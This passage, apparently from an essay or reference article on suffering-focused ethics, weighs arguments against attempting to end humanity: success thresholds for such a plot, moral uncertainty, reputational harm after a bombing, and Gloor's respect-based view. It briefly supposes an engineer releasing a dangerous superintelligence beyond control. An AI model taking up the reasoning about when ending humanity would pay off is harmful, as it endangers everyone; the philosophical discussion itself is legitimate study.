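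On these numbers, a plot would be worth it only if it had more than a 2.5% chance of success. A lone extremist's chance is far lower, but a ruler with Smart's weapon would exceed the threshold, so the argument from cooperation fails for the ruler. An engineer able to release a dangerous superintelligence might also exceed it, but would still have to worry about what the AI did next.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Someone might be 70% confident in absolute negative utilitarianism and 30% confident in a view on which losing humanity's future would be a catastrophe. If the loss is more than about 2.3 times as bad under the second view as the suffering that extinction would prevent is under the first, that person should want humanity to survive. DiGiovanni adds that uncertainty also gives people with other views a reason to work against s-risks, because nearly everyone agrees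 that severe suffering is bad.

This argument assumes that one can compare the stakes across theories, and there is no agreed way to do so. A person with only 1% confidence in a lexical theory that gives any suffering infinite weight might end up following it anyway. The argument also gives no reason for restraint to someone who has no doubts. Some philosophers add that survival keeps options open, since survivors can still reconsider. DiGiovanni answers that in many futures with s-risks people have already lost control and have no options left, so keeping options open is a reason to prevent those futures as well as extinction.

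Violence also damages the cause it is meant to serve. After the Palm Springs bombing, antinatalists condemned the bomber, who had used their arguments. If people associated suffering-focused ethics with murder, AI companies and safety institutes would have good reason to shut out the researchers who hope to work through them. But this is only a reason against attempts that are likely to fail, because if somebody did kill everyone, nobody would be left to blame the cause.

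Gloor also gives a reason not to end humanity that does not depend on the odds of success. Gloor divides morality into two parts, care for others and respect for their life goals. Care may be mainly about preventing suffering, but respect rules out ending humanity while people want it to continue, even for a ruler certain of success. Gloor accepts that this holds only if the future will be good enough for people to want it to go on. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to accept the part about respect, so only the practical arguments apply to them.
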